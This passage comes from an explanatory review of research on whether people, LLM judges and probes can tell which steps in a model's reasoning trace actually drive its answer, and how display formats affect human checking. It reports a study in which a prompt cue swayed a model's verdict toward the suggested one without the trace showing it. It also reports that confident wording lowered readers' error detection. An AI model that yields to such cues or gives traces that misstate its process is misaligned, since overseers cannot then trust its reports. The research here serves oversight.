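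The same point affects how to read one of their main findings. They counted the responses that stayed more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onward. For Qwen3-1.7B, this share rose from 24% with thinking off to 61% with thinking on. They conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

But the probability at the first step includes all the reasoning the model has yet to do. A model that needed 300 steps to solve a problem, and always got them right, would score 100% from the start. So the rise shows that success became more predictable, not that the reasoning was unnecessary. Datta and colleagues' forced answers are better evidence of whether the reasoning was necessary, because forcing an answer cuts the reasoning off. Du and colleagues also left out the longest fifth of the responses written with thinking on, which may have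 come from harder problems.

Sometimes no step in a trace matters much because the prompt has already settled the answer. Du and colleagues gave the same model 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most people had judged the author to be in the wrong. Adding a cue that suggested the opposite raised the share of answers agreeing with that suggestion from 37% to 95%. It also lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most responses with the cue, no step changed the outcome much, not even one that mentioned the cue.

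### Finding the turning points by reading

Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could tell from the text which steps mattered. Four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, acted as judges and rated every step. The larger ones did better than chance, but on a standard measure of ranking, the best score was only about a ninth of the highest possible given the noise in the measurements. The researchers also trained "critics", built from the same four models, on responses whose turning points they had already measured.

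The table shows how many of the steps that the stronger critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. The ceilings estimate what a perfect critic would score, given the noise. They are cautious estimates, so a critic can sometimes score above them.

| Final answer | Familiar problem sets | Ceiling | New problem set | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% | 55–72% | 61–62% |
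| Right | 8–16% | 72% | 18–29% | 56% |

The critics were good at finding the most important steps in wrong responses but poor at finding them in correct ones. They may have succeeded partly because the most important step in a wrong response is often the one where the model states its answer, which is easy to spot without following the reasoning. The judges and critics were fairly small models, so their failures don't prove that the text lacks the information needed to identify the important steps.

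*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger reader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had similar trouble. The study counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the correct answer without it, which is closer to reliance than a turning point is. It used only problems that the models usually failed without reasoning. From the written traces, Gemini distinguished important steps from removable ones with at most 60% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Probes on the activations of the model that wrote the trace reached at least 80%.

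In another test, Nikankin and colleagues removed steps one at a time, starting with those that Gemini ranked as least important, to find a small set that was still enough for the right answer. Removing steps in a random order left a smaller set in all ten combinations of model and problem set, so Gemini's ranking, which was based on reading the text, was worse than none. The removal test also avoids a possible bias in the probe test, where the labels came from the model's own internal signals and could favour the probes. Because of that possible bias, the researchers repeated the probe test with other labels.

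### People are better at finding mistakes

People are much better at finding mistakes in an argument than at identifying its causes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 people solutions to school maths problems, many with a planted error. Participants had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, find the faulty step. They succeeded 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with a graph whose arrows showed which quantities went into each calculation.

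An interactive text version with coloured highlights, which showed one step at a time, reached 80.6% without a graph, so more than half of the improvement was possible without arrows to make the links explicit.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested both abilities in the same 50 people. Participants looked for planted errors in some traces and picked the step that led most directly to the answer in others. The traces came in six formats, three of which appear below. An agreement score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

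| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound traces | Agreement on the key step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 0.30 |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 0.26 |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 0.19 |

With plain steps, people found nearly every error but agreed only weakly about which step was key. They can't all have been right, but the study didn't measure which step drove the answer. Such disagreement may arise partly because people check different things first. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people looked first at the model's plan, others at its main assumptions, and others at signs that it was repeating itself.

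Structure seems to help in one of these studies and hurt in the other. Zhou and colleagues showed the same reasoning in different layouts, whereas Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the wording and length varied too. Lim and colleagues also had only about 50 judgements per format in the error test. Still, their results give a reason not to judge formats by popularity, since the plan format received the most votes for overall favourite.

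Some mistakes are much harder to see than others. For Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was acceptable. These are the shares who said that the reasoning contained an error:

| What the researchers had done to the reasoning | Reported an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5% |
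| Removed a premise or step | 39.4% |
| Added a detail that was not in the picture or text | 66.3% |
| Added a contradiction | 69.0% |

Phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt" also made readers less likely to report an error (40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording). People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

Some readers may have thought the missing steps were too obvious to state, in which case those omissions were harmless. But the result is a bad sign for completeness, because the omissions left a gap in the argument and most readers didn't report one. System B's omission of the passenger's loyalty status is probably even harder to notice, because P1 to P4 support the conclusion without it, so there is no gap.

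### A clearer display of the same text

Long traces are tiring to read, so *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) introduces two displays that group the steps into phases, such as exploring a solution and verifying it. A language model summarizes each phase, and users can open the summary to see the original text. Eighteen people tried both displays and the plain text, with a different DeepSeek-R1 trace each time.

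The displays made the traces easier to follow. Participants' summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with the displays and 1 with plain text, and one of the displays significantly reduced the effort they reported. All but one participant preferred a display to plain text. But the displays didn't help people judge whether the answer was correct. Of the 18 participants, 17 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with one display and 16 with the other. The problems were easy, which left almost no room for improvement.

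One participant said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result". The displays can't provide that understanding by themselves, because they only reorganise what the model wrote. Felder and colleagues say that ReTrace doesn't address whether a trace accurately describes the model's underlying process.

Text that helps a model may also differ from text that is clear to people. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that training on DeepSeek-R1's traces improved models' accuracy the most, yet people rated those traces the hardest to understand. Correct traces generated by an algorithm were the easiest to understand and improved accuracy the least.

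### Checking an argument and identifying its causes

A reader can check an argument with the text and some knowledge of the subject, but needs evidence about the model to identify what caused the answer. When Systems A and B print identical text, even a careful expert could not tell them apart by reading it.

Real traces may contain more clues, because different processes often produce different text. The trained critics found some turning points, but they had learned from thousands of measured examples. A person reading a chatbot's trace rarely finds out which steps changed the answer, and so has little chance to learn to recognize them.

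Explicit premise links therefore directly help readers only to check the argument, because they identify which statements to examine, not which ones the model used. A reader who takes a link as a record of the model's process may even become more confident in a false account, since a neat diagram looks like a description of how something works. Links can still help indirectly, because readers can use them to choose which steps to edit in a test of causal dependence.
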